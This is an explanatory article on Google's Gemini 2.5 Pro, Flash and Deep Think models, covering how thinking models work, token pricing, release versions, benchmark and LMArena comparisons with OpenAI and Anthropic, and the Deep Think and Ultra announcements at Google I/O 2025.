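# The launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Deep Think and Google I/O 2025

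## What did Google release in spring 2025, and what is a "thinking" model?

Gemini 2.5 is a family of large language models that Google released between March and July 2025. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, has built the Gemini line since 2023, and the same models run the Gemini chatbot. The first, Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, appeared on 25 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and faster model, followed on 17 April. In May, at its I/O developer conference, Google announced Deep Think, a slower and more thorough mode of Pro. It declared Pro and Flash stable on 17 June.

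In the launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) presented Pro as a "thinking model" and claimed that it had a clear lead on common benchmarks. Developers could try it immediately in Google AI Studio, a website for testing Google's models, and paying subscribers could select it in the Gemini app. Businesses on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's AI platform, had to wait. On 4 April, Google added a paid version for developers who wanted to use the model more heavily.

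Language models read and write text in tokens, and Google charges by the token. A token is about four characters, and 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words, according to Google's developer documentation page *Gemini models*. The context window is how much a model can take in at once. Pro launched with a window of one million tokens, enough for several long novels or a large body of code, and it accepted images, sound and video as well as text. Kavukcuoglu promised two million tokens "soon", but the stable version Google released in June still had 1,048,576, about half the window of the older Gemini 1.5 Pro.

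### How a thinking model works

A language model produces one token at a time, and for each token the network makes one pass over the text so far, called a forward pass. Most earlier models began their reply on the first pass, so if a user asked for the probability that two dice add up to 7, the first token was already part of the answer. *Gemini 2.5*, the Gemini Team's (2025) technical report on the model family, describes this as a limit of past Gemini models, because answering immediately restricts how much computation can go into a hard question.

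A thinking model writes out intermediate reasoning before it replies. To find the chance that two dice add up to 7, it might note that there are 36 equally likely outcomes, list the six pairs that add up to 7, and reduce 6/36 to 1/6. Each of these reasoning tokens joins the text that the network reads on the next pass, so a later step can build on an earlier one or correct it. According to the Gemini Team, this stage can take up to tens of thousands of forward passes. In the conference talk *Thinking Deeper in Gemini*, Google DeepMind researcher Rae (2025) described it as a loop of extra computation, adjustable in length, before the final answer. Other companies use "reasoning model" for much the same thing.

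Older models could also write out their working if a user asked them to. Google added training that makes the working useful, using reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring system rewards some attempts over others, and the training process adjusts the network to make the rewarded kind more likely. For some tasks, a program can check the result, such as whether a maths answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests. The Gemini Team calls rewards based on these checks "verifiable rewards" and says that Google increased the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning. For work that no program can check, Google used another model's judgement as the reward. Some of the training tasks also required several actions in a row and the use of tools such as a search engine. The Gemini Team doesn't give the mix of tasks or say how much of the training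 relied on checkable answers.

Google had already tried the idea in Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an experimental model separate from the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash, which went into public preview on 19 December 2024. With 2.5, Google built the reasoning stage into its main models and made it work with images, sound, video and very long inputs. Kavukcuoglu wrote that all of Google's future models would have this stage. He attributed the gains to a stronger base model as well as better training afterwards, so the reasoning stage accounts for only part of the improvement from 2.0 to 2.5.

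The model also sets the length of its own reasoning. *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Flash* (Doshi, 2025) sorts sample questions by how much reasoning they tend to trigger. Translating "thank you" into Spanish needs little. The two-dice problem and fitting five hours of basketball around a work schedule need a moderate amount. Calculating the maximum bending stress in a loaded steel beam needs a lot.

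The Gemini Team tested whether more thinking improves answers by varying the number of reasoning tokens the model could use on three benchmarks, one each for competition maths, programming and graduate-level science. Accuracy rose with the token allowance on all three. This is decent evidence for problems of this kind, but all three tests have answers that a program can mark, and the training rewarded the same kind of task. The results are much weaker evidence about whether an extra ten thousand tokens would improve a letter or a summary.

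Users don't see most of this text. According to Google's developer guide, *Gemini thinking*, the service returns a summary of the reasoning on request. The developer pays for all of the reasoning, not just the summary.

### What Google disclosed about the design

All the Gemini 2.5 models are sparse mixture-of-experts networks. In a conventional network, every parameter (a number that training adjusts) takes part in processing every token. In a sparse mixture of experts, the designers divide part of the network into many sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component learns to send each token to only a few of them. This lets a company build a very large model without running all of it for every token.

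Flash gets much of its ability from a bigger model through distillation. A language model normally learns from the token that actually came next in a piece of text. In distillation, it learns from a larger "teacher" model that assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so it also learns which alternatives were nearly as good. Storing these probabilities takes a lot of space, because the vocabulary is large and every position in the training text has its own set. Google therefore kept only k entries from each set. The Gemini Team writes that storage and data traffic still grew by a factor of k, but it considered the better small model worth this increase. The report does not give the value of k.

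The report gives more detail about the training system. Google trained the family on its own TPUv5p chips, in several pods of 8,960 chips each, spread over more than one data centre. Hardware failed several times an hour. In the older set-up, a failure could stop training for ten minutes or more while engineers waited for healthy machines. The new software continued with fewer chips and lost only tens of seconds. Some faulty chips keep running but return wrong numbers, so the system repeated any step that looked suspicious. It repeated about 0.25% of steps and found real hardware corruption in 6% of those repeats. The chips spent 93.4% of the run doing useful computation.

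Still, an outsider can't work out the size of the project from these figures. The report gives no parameter count or total training compute, and readers can't calculate the total without knowing how many pods Google used and for how long. The report describes the training data only as web pages, code, images, audio and video up to January 2025, with no list of sources.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash and the price of thinking

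In the 17 April preview of Flash, developers could turn thinking off or limit its length by setting a thinking budget of 0 to 24,576 tokens. Doshi called Flash Google's first "fully hybrid" reasoning model for this reason. On an easy question, the model stops well short of the budget. 9to5Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with 'thinking budget' rolling out to devs, Gemini app* noted at the time that people had no such control in the Gemini app, where Flash was open to everyone. Pro later got a budget of 128 to 32,768 tokens, but nobody could turn its thinking off completely.

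At launch, input cost $0.15 per million tokens, and output cost $0.60 per million with thinking off and $3.50 with thinking on. A developer asked on Google's forum whether reasoning tokens also counted as output, and they did. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI* applied the $3.50 rate to "response and reasoning" together, and Google's developer guide also defines the charge as the sum of output and thinking tokens.

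This made a large difference to the bill. Take a query of 1,000 input tokens with a 500-token answer:

- With thinking off, the input costs $0.00015 and the answer $0.00030, for a total of $0.00045.
- With 8,000 tokens of thinking, the input still costs $0.00015, but Google now charges for 8,500 output tokens at the higher rate, which comes to $0.02975. The total is about $0.030.

The second query costs about 66 times as much as the first because it uses 17 times as many output tokens, and each of them, including the 500 in the visible answer, costs nearly six times as much.

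Real use was a bit messier. Simon Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Flash*, an independent developer, tried the model on launch day by asking it to write code for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle:

| Setting | Thinking tokens | Other output tokens | Cost in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 25 | 1,705 | 0.10 |
| Default | 2,702 | 4,266 | 2.44 |
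| Maximum budget (24,576) | 3,023 | 5,174 | 2.87 |

The default setting cost about 24 times as much as no thinking, partly because the drawing code was longer. At the maximum setting the model used barely an eighth of its thinking budget, which fits Doshi's description of the budget as a ceiling. Willison felt that it had "over-thought" the last drawing. With the budget set to zero, the model still used 25 thinking tokens. Google's Logan Kilpatrick told Willison that this happened in rare cases and that the lower rate still applied. These are single runs of one odd prompt, so the ratios will vary a good deal between tasks.

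On Google Cloud, Flash without thinking had the same text prices as Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model it replaced. On Google's Gemini API, the more direct route for developers, it cost 50% more than the old model, which cost $0.10 and $0.40 by Willison's figures. 9to5Google's report that the new model would match the old one's cost was therefore true on Google Cloud but not on the API.

On 17 June, Google stopped charging different prices for output with and without thinking. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, a post on the stable releases, admitted that the two prices had confused developers. Input went up to $0.30 per million tokens, and all output now cost $2.50. The same query then cost $0.00155 with thinking off and about $0.0216 with 8,000 thinking tokens, or about 14 times as much. The gap narrowed mainly because the query without thinking now cost more than three times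 its old price, though the query with thinking also got 28% cheaper. For customers who wanted the lowest price, Google now offered a third, smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with thinking off by default.

### Versions and release labels

"Gemini 2.5 Pro" was the name of several different models over these three months. The dates here come from Google's release notes.

| Model | Version | Release date (2025) | Label |
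|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | 03-25 | 25 March | Experimental |
| Pro | 03-25 | 4 April | Preview, with billing |
| Pro | 05-06 | 6 May | Preview |
| Pro | 06-05 | 5 June | Preview |
| Pro | Stable, same model as 06-05 | 17 June | General availability |
| Flash | 04-17 | 17 April | Preview |
| Flash | 05-20 | 20 May | Preview |
| Flash | Stable, same model as 05-20 | 17 June | General availability |

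The labels indicate how much a developer can rely on a version. According to Google's 2025 documentation, the company releases experimental models to gather feedback, and may replace them without notice or never make them stable. Google usually charges for preview models and sets tighter usage limits on them than on stable models. It warned that previews, too, might not suit commercial products. A model in "general availability" is stable and "usually" doesn't change.

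Google could change the model behind a preview's name. When it released the 05-06 version of Pro, it also redirected requests for the 03-25 preview to the new model, so developers who asked for the March version by its date got the May one. Test scores recorded for the 03-25 preview after 6 May could therefore be from a different model. By October 2026, Google had relaxed its terms to say that previews "may be used for production" and to give developers at least two weeks' notice before removing one.

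Google has retired Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash from the Gemini API. On 18 September 2026 it limited them to existing users and said they were not deprecated. About six weeks later it deprecated them, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that collects Google's notices. Since 1 December 2026, the API has sent requests for 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and requests for 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, charging the newer model's price. Only 2.5 Flash-Lite remains available in the API. Developers who switch to the newer models must set a general thinking level, such as "low" or "high", instead of a budget in tokens.

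## How far ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic was Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably the strongest publicly available general model when Google released it in March 2025. Its overall lead lasted about three weeks, until OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April. Even during those weeks, Anthropic's Claude was better at repairing real software. In the launch post, Kavukcuoglu wrote that Pro had entered LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, in first place "by a significant margin", which was accurate. He also claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but this was true of only some tests. On others, its lead was tiny or it was behind.

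### The benchmarks in March

Google compared Pro with OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 from Elon Musk's company xAI, and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The scores below come from Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April. Where Google listed single-attempt and multiple-attempt scores separately, these are the single-attempt scores.

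| Benchmark | What it measures | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions written by experts in many fields | 18.8% | 14.0% (o3-mini) |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | 84.0% | 80.2% (Grok 3) |
| AIME 2025 | Competition maths with numerical answers | 86.7% | 86.5% (o3-mini) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in open-source software | 63.8% | 70.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
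| LiveCodeBench v5 | Writing programs that solve contest problems | 70.4% | 74.1% (o3-mini) |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions, answered from memory | 52.9% | 62.5% (GPT-4.5) |

The full comparison had 12 benchmarks. *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, counted seven on which Gemini beat every rival. Seven out of 12 slightly understates Gemini's performance, because Google had no rival scores for two of the benchmarks.

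Some of the seven wins were narrow. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so Gemini's lead of 0.2 percentage points is a small fraction of one problem. Its lead on GPQA was seven or eight of 198 questions. The gap was bigger on Humanity's Last Exam, but o3-mini's score covers only the questions without images. Fast Company Middle East noted that OpenAI's Deep Research had scored higher on that exam, but Deep Research can search the web, and Kavukcuoglu's claim covered only models without tools.

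Gemini's widest margin was on MRCR, which tests whether a model can keep track of details in a very long conversation. It scored 94.5% on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, against 64.0% for GPT-4.5. But it trailed on Fiction.liveBench, which asks about long stories. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025)*, the research group Epoch AI lists Gemini at 67% on that test and earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic at 83%.

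An outside test gives better support to Google's claim to lead in mathematics. AIME requires only a final number, so a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested 11 models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require written proofs. Each model tried every problem four times, and two experts marked each solution. Gemini averaged 10.3 points out of 42. o3-mini, its equal on AIME, averaged 0.9, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 and the original R1 averaged 2.0 or less.

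That lead is much clearer than the one on AIME, though the score would still be poor for a mathematician. Nearly all of Gemini's points came from the two easiest problems, and one of its most frequent mistakes was citing sources that don't exist. The judges marked its work after the first batch, so the marking wasn't fully anonymous. The lead didn't last, because o3 and o4-mini later scored 9.1 and 8.0, too close to Gemini's score for such a small test to show which model was better.

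### One attempt or several

A model usually scores higher when it gets several tries at a question and the tester has a way to choose one answer without looking at the solution. xAI let Grok 3 answer each AIME 2025 problem 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised its score from 77.3% to 93.3%. Anthropic had Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce several answers in parallel and used an internal scoring system to pick one, which raised its GPQA score from 78.2% to 84.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower than these multiple-try results on both tests.

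Kavukcuoglu set such results aside because the extra attempts increase cost. Excluding them is reasonable, but Google didn't apply the same rule to its own score on SWE-bench Verified. For this test, a company connects its model to software that lets it read files, edit code and run programs. Kavukcuoglu wrote only that Gemini had scored 63.8% with "a custom agent setup". Three weeks later, Google explained in the model card that this set-up produced several solutions and re-scored them using Gemini's own judgement. Gemini was 6.5 points behind Claude even with several tries.

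In the June technical report, the Gemini Team gave separate scores for the two conditions, 59.6% for a single attempt and 67.2% for multiple attempts. These scores are for the June version of Pro, so they don't show exactly what the March version would have scored with one attempt. But extra attempts could add 7.6 points, which is more than the gap between Gemini and Claude in March.

Google also took most of its rivals' scores from their own announcements. On SWE-bench, each company used different software around its model, and the Gemini Team warned that the results "aren't directly comparable", so a difference of two or three points means very little.

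### After o3 and Claude 4

By May, Gemini trailed on several tests it had led in March, according to Google's own figures. In Google's updated model card of 9 May, o3 beat the March version of Gemini on Humanity's Last Exam, AIME 2025, image questions and Aider Polyglot, a test of editing code in several programming languages. Google's May update of Pro didn't regain the lead on these tests. It was better at writing code, and its LiveCodeBench score rose from 70.4% to 75.6%, but it scored lower than the March version on nine of the 11 benchmarks Google reported for both. Most of the drops were between one and four points.

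The June version did better. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 22 May. The Gemini Team compared them as follows:

| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) | o3 | o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 86.4% | 83.3% | 81.4% | 79.6% | 75.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21.6% | 20.3% | 18.1% | 10.7% | 7.8% |
| Aider Polyglot | 82.2% | 79.6% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 61.3% |
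| AIME 2025 | 88.0% | 88.9% | 92.7% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 74.2% | 72.0% | 75.8% | 51.1% | 48.9% |
| SWE-bench, single attempt | 59.6% | 69.1% | 68.1% | 72.5% | 72.7% |
| SWE-bench, multiple attempts | 67.2% | — | — | 79.4% | 80.2% |

Gemini was ahead of both Claude models on every row except SWE-bench, where Sonnet 4 beat it by about 13 points in both the single-attempt and multiple-attempt conditions. The gap is only 5.5 points if Gemini's multiple-attempt score is compared with Sonnet's single-attempt score.

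The differences between Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores and those of OpenAI's models were mostly small, and some depended on Google's choices. Gemini's 54.0% on SimpleQA was the highest score among the models in the Gemini Team's report, but the team had left out GPT-4.5, which scored 62.5% in Google's March table. On LiveCodeBench, Google DeepMind's website listed Gemini at 69.0%, while the report listed it at 74.2% for the same period. o3's score falls between those two figures, so whether Gemini was ahead depends on which one is used.

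The March version of Pro scored 144 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, and ranked first of 99 models at its release. The May version scored 141 and ranked fourth, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025)*. Part of that drop may be an error, since Epoch lists a GPQA score of 67% for the May version, while Google reported 83.0%. The June version scored 145 but ranked third, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jun 2025)*, because an OpenAI model from 16 April scored 147.

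The same page has more evidence that Gemini's weak point was long software work. On SWE-bench, Epoch lists the June version at 58%, the OpenAI model at 62% and an Anthropic model from 22 May at 71%. Epoch also lists estimates from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, of the length of task each model can finish about half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Gemini's figure was 39 minutes, the OpenAI model's two hours and the Anthropic model's one hour and 40 minutes.

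### What a 40-point lead on LMArena means

Unlike these tests, LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, rates models by users' votes. A user types in any request, reads two answers from anonymous models and votes for the better one. Because some models face stronger opponents than others, LMArena uses a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model instead of counting wins. It gives each model a strength, choosing the set of strengths that best fits all the votes. Two models' ratings can therefore be compared even if the models have never met, as long as they are linked through matchups with other models.

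The ratings use the scale of the Elo system in chess. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected share of the votes between them, leaving out ties, is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Buntz (2025) reported in *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model tops LMArena by close to 40 points* that Gemini led the runner-up by that margin at launch. With a 40-point lead, users would prefer Gemini's answer in about 56 of 100 votes, since 1/(1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 0.56.

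This was a big lead by the leaderboard's standards. Nathan Lambert, in *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's second chance with AI*, wrote that a new leader is normally "barely ahead" and that only GPT-4 Turbo had made a bigger jump to the top. But the lead shrank quickly. The Batch soon reported Gemini at 1,437 and an updated GPT-4o from OpenAI at 1,406, a 31-point gap that means Gemini would win about 54% of the votes between the two.

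In March, Gemini 2.5 Pro was well behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet on WebDev Arena, where people vote on working web pages. Willison (2025) noted in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that the May update took first place there. The June version gained 24 points on the main leaderboard and reached 1,470, according to *Google previews upgraded Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting coding gains*.

### Did the leaderboard favour Google?

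About a month after the launch, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena gave large companies an unfair advantage. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes competing models. The team found that LMArena let some companies test several unreleased versions at once and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, the team counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been on the site under the codename "nebula", according to Beebom's *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5 Pro, Shattering Records on Humanity's Last Exam*.

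Private testing can raise a score through luck alone. Each rating is based on a limited number of votes, so it will be a bit too high or too low. A company that tests ten equally good versions and publishes the top score will probably publish one that is too high. To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap about as big as Gemini's lead.

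They also ran a simulation, but the paper reports its result inconsistently. In the summary of findings, testing 10 versions gains about 100 points, while in the main text, testing 20 gains about 50.

Google also received more data than most companies. Singh and colleagues estimated that 19.2% of all the arena's data went to Google, and that a single Google model took part in as many as 34% of the votes in a day. The extra data could matter if a company trains on the requests that arena users type. When the researchers raised the share of arena data in a small model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that imitates the arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The experiment doesn't show whether Google trained Gemini this way.

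LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had published its policy in March 2024. It pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. It also objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and 500 fixed questions, so a gain there is weak evidence of a gain in human votes. It said the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes came in.

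LMArena's one concession was to mark a company's score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrived if the company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. Singh and colleagues found 10 versions from Google, too few to trigger this rule.

Taking 11 points off Gemini's lead leaves 29, and it would still win about 54% of the votes. A 50-point effect would wipe out the lead. LMArena's estimate is probably closer to the truth for Gemini, because a lucky score should fall once the public starts voting, and Gemini's fell only from 1,443 at its debut to 1,437 in The Batch's later count. This is fairly weak evidence, since the early votes presumably still counted towards the later score. If a company's versions really differ, private testing also helps it find the one that arena users like best. New votes can't correct for that, and other customers may want different things.

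### The competition for users

In March 2025, many people still thought of Google as the company whose first chatbot, Bard, had fallen behind ChatGPT. Lambert called Gemini 2.5 Pro Google's "second chance" and wrote that the company had "the best models again". In *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recommended Gemini for reasoning, Claude for conversation and for coding that wasn't especially tricky, and GPT-4o for making images.

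OpenAI released that image generator on the same day as Gemini 2.5 Pro (*Introducing 4o Image Generation*, 2025), and the image generator got far more attention. Fortune's AI newsletter led with it and gave Gemini a short item further down (Lazzaro, *OpenAI and Microsoft add new image generation and AI agent features*, 2025). Lazzaro argued that OpenAI had a "huge edge" because it could immediately put a new feature in front of hundreds of millions of people. Zackary Nado, a Google DeepMind engineer, joked that "It wouldn't be a Gemini launch without an OAI launch" (quoted in *Fun With GPT-4o Image Generation*).

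OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also thought the audience mattered more than the model. In an interview that Lambert quoted, he was asked whether a site with a billion daily users or the best model would be worth more in five years, and he chose the site. Lambert largely agreed. He found Gemini bland in conversation, and slow because it reasoned before even simple replies. He thought Google should sell its models to developers and stop trying to beat ChatGPT at its own business.

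The user numbers at the time fit this view. In a court case, Google put the Gemini app at about 350 million monthly users in March 2025 and estimated that ChatGPT had about 600 million, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Has 350 Million Monthly Users, Reveals Court Hearing* (2025). The Decoder's *Google's Gemini chatbot claims 350 million users* cautioned that Google had a reason to look small, because the case concerned its dominance in search. By the time of the technical report in June, the app had 400 million users.

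Lambert's advice now looks too pessimistic about the Gemini app. SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* reported the milestone in August 2026, and Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) put the gain over the past year at 350 million. OpenAI is still ahead. Its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September reported 1.2 billion weekly users, a count that leaves out people who visit only once or twice a month.

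The lead in model quality has kept shifting between companies. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon topped one AI index in late October 2026, according to Rijo. By 17 November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

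## What were Deep Think and the Ultra subscription announced at Google I/O?

Deep Think is a mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro that works on several possible solutions at once and compares them before answering. Google announced it at I/O on 20 May 2025, together with Google AI Ultra, a $249.99 monthly subscription that would include it. Subscribers got the mode ten weeks later, in a weaker version than the one that reached the gold-medal standard at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad.

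### The keynote

Google had no new version of Pro to show because it had released its latest update two weeks earlier. In *Google I/O 2025*, the edited text of his keynote, chief executive Sundar Pichai (2025) explained that Google used to save its best models for the conference, but was now just as likely to release one "on a Tuesday in March", as it had with 2.5 Pro.

The rest of the news about the 2.5 models was fairly minor. An updated Flash used 20 to 30% fewer tokens in Google's own tests and ranked second to Pro on LMArena. Developers got "thought summaries", which sort the model's raw reasoning under headings and note when it uses a tool. In its I/O post, Google also promised thinking budgets for Pro, including an option to turn thinking off, but Pro never got that option. Gemini 2.5 came to Google Search in the US that week.

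Google also introduced Veo 3, which makes video with sound, and Agent Mode, which would do errands such as searching for an apartment.

### How Deep Think works

An ordinary thinking model writes a single chain of reasoning, so it can use thousands of tokens on an approach that cannot work. Petrov and colleagues saw a related problem in the olympiad proofs they marked, where a model often tried the same wrong strategy in all four attempts. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking tried several strategies in one attempt, but explored each too briefly to make progress.

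Deep Think develops the alternatives further. Google's descriptions suggest roughly these steps, which may overlap:

1. The model starts several lines of reasoning about the same problem. In an example from TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025), it tries a proof by contradiction while also testing approaches based on two known theorems.
2. It looks for flaws in each line.
3. It revises the promising ones, or combines parts of several.
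4. It writes one final answer.

Google encouraged the model to use this longer reasoning through reinforcement learning. The training data included multi-step problems and theorem-proving, and Google also gave the model a selection of good solutions to maths problems.

Majority voting, which xAI used for Grok 3's best AIME score, also relies on several attempts, but they are separate and a program only counts their final answers. If ten attempts give the answer 12 five times, 15 three times and two other numbers once each, voting picks 12, even if only the attempts that reached 15 were sound. Deep Think could in principle find the flaw in the more popular argument, or combine useful steps from different attempts. It can also work on proofs and web pages, where voting fails because no two answers are identical.

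All this depends on the model telling good reasoning from bad, which is hard. Petrov and colleagues asked o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to mark olympiad proofs, and gave them a marking scheme and a correct solution. They still awarded up to 22 times as many points as the human judges. Deep Think may judge reasoning better, but the Gemini Team's technical report covers the mode in one paragraph and has no figures on this.

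Google hasn't disclosed how many lines of reasoning Deep Think runs, how they share information, how it settles on an answer or how much computing an answer takes. TechCrunch called the approach "multi-agent", according to ETCentric's *Google Intros Deep Think Reasoning Model for AI Ultra Subs* (2025), but Google uses only the term "parallel thinking", which could mean separate copies of the model or something else. Google did publish the output limit, which is 192,000 tokens against about 65,000 for ordinary Pro. The gains over Pro could therefore come from the parallel reasoning, the longer output or the extra maths training, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributes.

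### The scores at I/O

Google showed three results for Deep Think. It scored 84.0% on MMMU, a test of questions with images, and 80.4% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, according to Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think* (2025). Beebom's *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think* (2025) reported that it scored 49.4% on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 34.5% for ordinary Pro.

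Deep Think's MMMU lead over o3, which had 82.9%, was tiny. The olympiad result looks more impressive, but the gain over ordinary Pro is about 6.3 points out of 42, slightly less than one fully solved problem is worth. There is also some doubt about ordinary Pro's score, because Petrov and colleagues had given it only 24.5%, ten percentage points below Google's figure. They probably marked the March version and Google probably used the May one, which could explain the difference. They didn't mark Deep Think, and according to Google DeepMind's website, all the Gemini results came from Google's own runs.

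Petrov and colleagues scored o3 and o4-mini a little below the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deep Think was probably well ahead of both, but nobody outside Google and its testers could check by how much.

### Gold for Google, bronze for subscribers

The International Mathematical Olympiad in July was a much better test, because the contest's coordinators marked the proofs by the same criteria they used for students. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported that the system solved five of the six problems perfectly and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal.

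A year earlier, two specialised Google systems had scored 28 points. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days. The 2025 system read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the contest's 4.5-hour limit.

Google had prepared it for the Olympiad with extra training on theorem-proving and general tips on Olympiad problems in its instructions. The organisers confirmed that the answers were correct but didn't examine the system that produced them. The problems were also unusually uneven in difficulty. Five were easy or medium by Olympiad standards and the sixth was extremely hard, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. Systems from OpenAI and a smaller company, Harmonic, solved the same five and scored no points on the sixth.

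Ultra subscribers got Deep Think on 1 August. Google's Logan Kilpatrick announced it as the model that had won the gold medal, then posted a correction, quoted by Willison, that it was a faster "variation" of that model. The gold-medal system could spend hours on a problem, and Google shared it only with a small group of mathematicians and academics. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) rated the subscribers' version at bronze level.

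Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) has these scores for the version that subscribers received:

| Benchmark | Deep Think | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 34.8% | 21.6% | 25.4% | 20.3% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 60.7% | 31.6% | 21.4% | 16.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 99.2% | 88.0% | 91.7% | 88.9% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 79.0% | 72.0% |

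On the Olympiad problems, Deep Think had one attempt, while the other models' scores were the best of 32. This favors the other models less than it appears to, because one attempt by Deep Think already contains several lines of reasoning. Google's definition of a "single attempt" in the June technical report ruled out this kind of parallel computation. Google also marked Deep Think's Olympiad answers itself, while the other scores came from an outside site, MathArena.

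Epoch AI tested the subscribers' version independently. Google paid for the work, but Epoch kept editorial control. Deep Think wasn't available through an API, so four evaluators entered 350 problems into the Gemini app by hand. The problems came from FrontierMath, Epoch's own benchmark, which ranges from advanced undergraduate to research level and is graded only on the final answer. Deep Think scored 29% on the main set and 10% on the hardest problems, both records at the time.

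Deep Think was much weaker at proofs. Epoch gave it two problems from the 2024 Olympiad ten times each, and it never solved either, although both were public before its training data ended. One problem asks how many tries a snail needs to cross a grid of hidden monsters. Deep Think gave the correct number, three, in four of its ten answers, but its reasoning was wrong every time.

It also failed a primary-school question: if a truck can carry 2,000 pounds, how many trucks do you need for 80 flagstones of 75 pounds each? The total weight is 6,000 pounds, which suggests three trucks, but each truck can hold only 26 whole stones, so you need four.

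Two professional mathematicians, Dan Romik and Paata Ivanisvili, found Deep Think useful as a research assistant. Romik asked it to look for errors in a textbook he had written. Many of the errors it reported were spurious, but it did catch a real logical error. Ivanisvili gave it eight research problems, and for six of them it cited work that didn't exist or didn't contain the claimed result.

### Why subscribers had to wait

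At I/O, Google restricted Deep Think to "trusted testers", who would use it through the API. The company said it wanted more time to run safety evaluations and get advice from safety experts. On the same day, Ben-Yair (2025) wrote in *Introducing Google AI Ultra* that Ultra subscribers would get Deep Think "in the coming weeks". According to the Gemini Team, testers and some advanced users received an experimental version in June.

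Safety was probably a real reason for the delay, since Google published the results of its evaluations on the day of the August release. It may not have been the only reason, because Google also used the time to improve the model, and Deep Think was expensive to run. Even paying subscribers got only a fixed number of prompts a day, and Google's announcement didn't give the number. According to TechTalks, Kilpatrick suggested that the limits were due to the huge running costs.

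### What $249.99 a month bought

Google AI Ultra was available only in the US at first. Besides the promise of Deep Think, it included:

- the highest usage limits in the Gemini app and early access to Veo 3
- higher limits in Flow, a filmmaking tool, and Whisk, which turns images into short videos
- Gemini in Gmail, Docs and the Chrome browser
- Project Mariner, an experimental agent that could handle up to ten web tasks at once
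- YouTube Premium and 30 terabytes of storage.

New customers paid half price for three months. Someone who subscribed on launch day to get Deep Think would have paid about $375 over three bills before it arrived.

TechSpot (2025) compared Ultra with OpenAI's top plan at $200 a month and Anthropic's at $100. But the $100 plan was the smaller version of Anthropic's Max subscription, and the larger version cost $200. Ultra therefore cost $50 a month more than either company's top plan.

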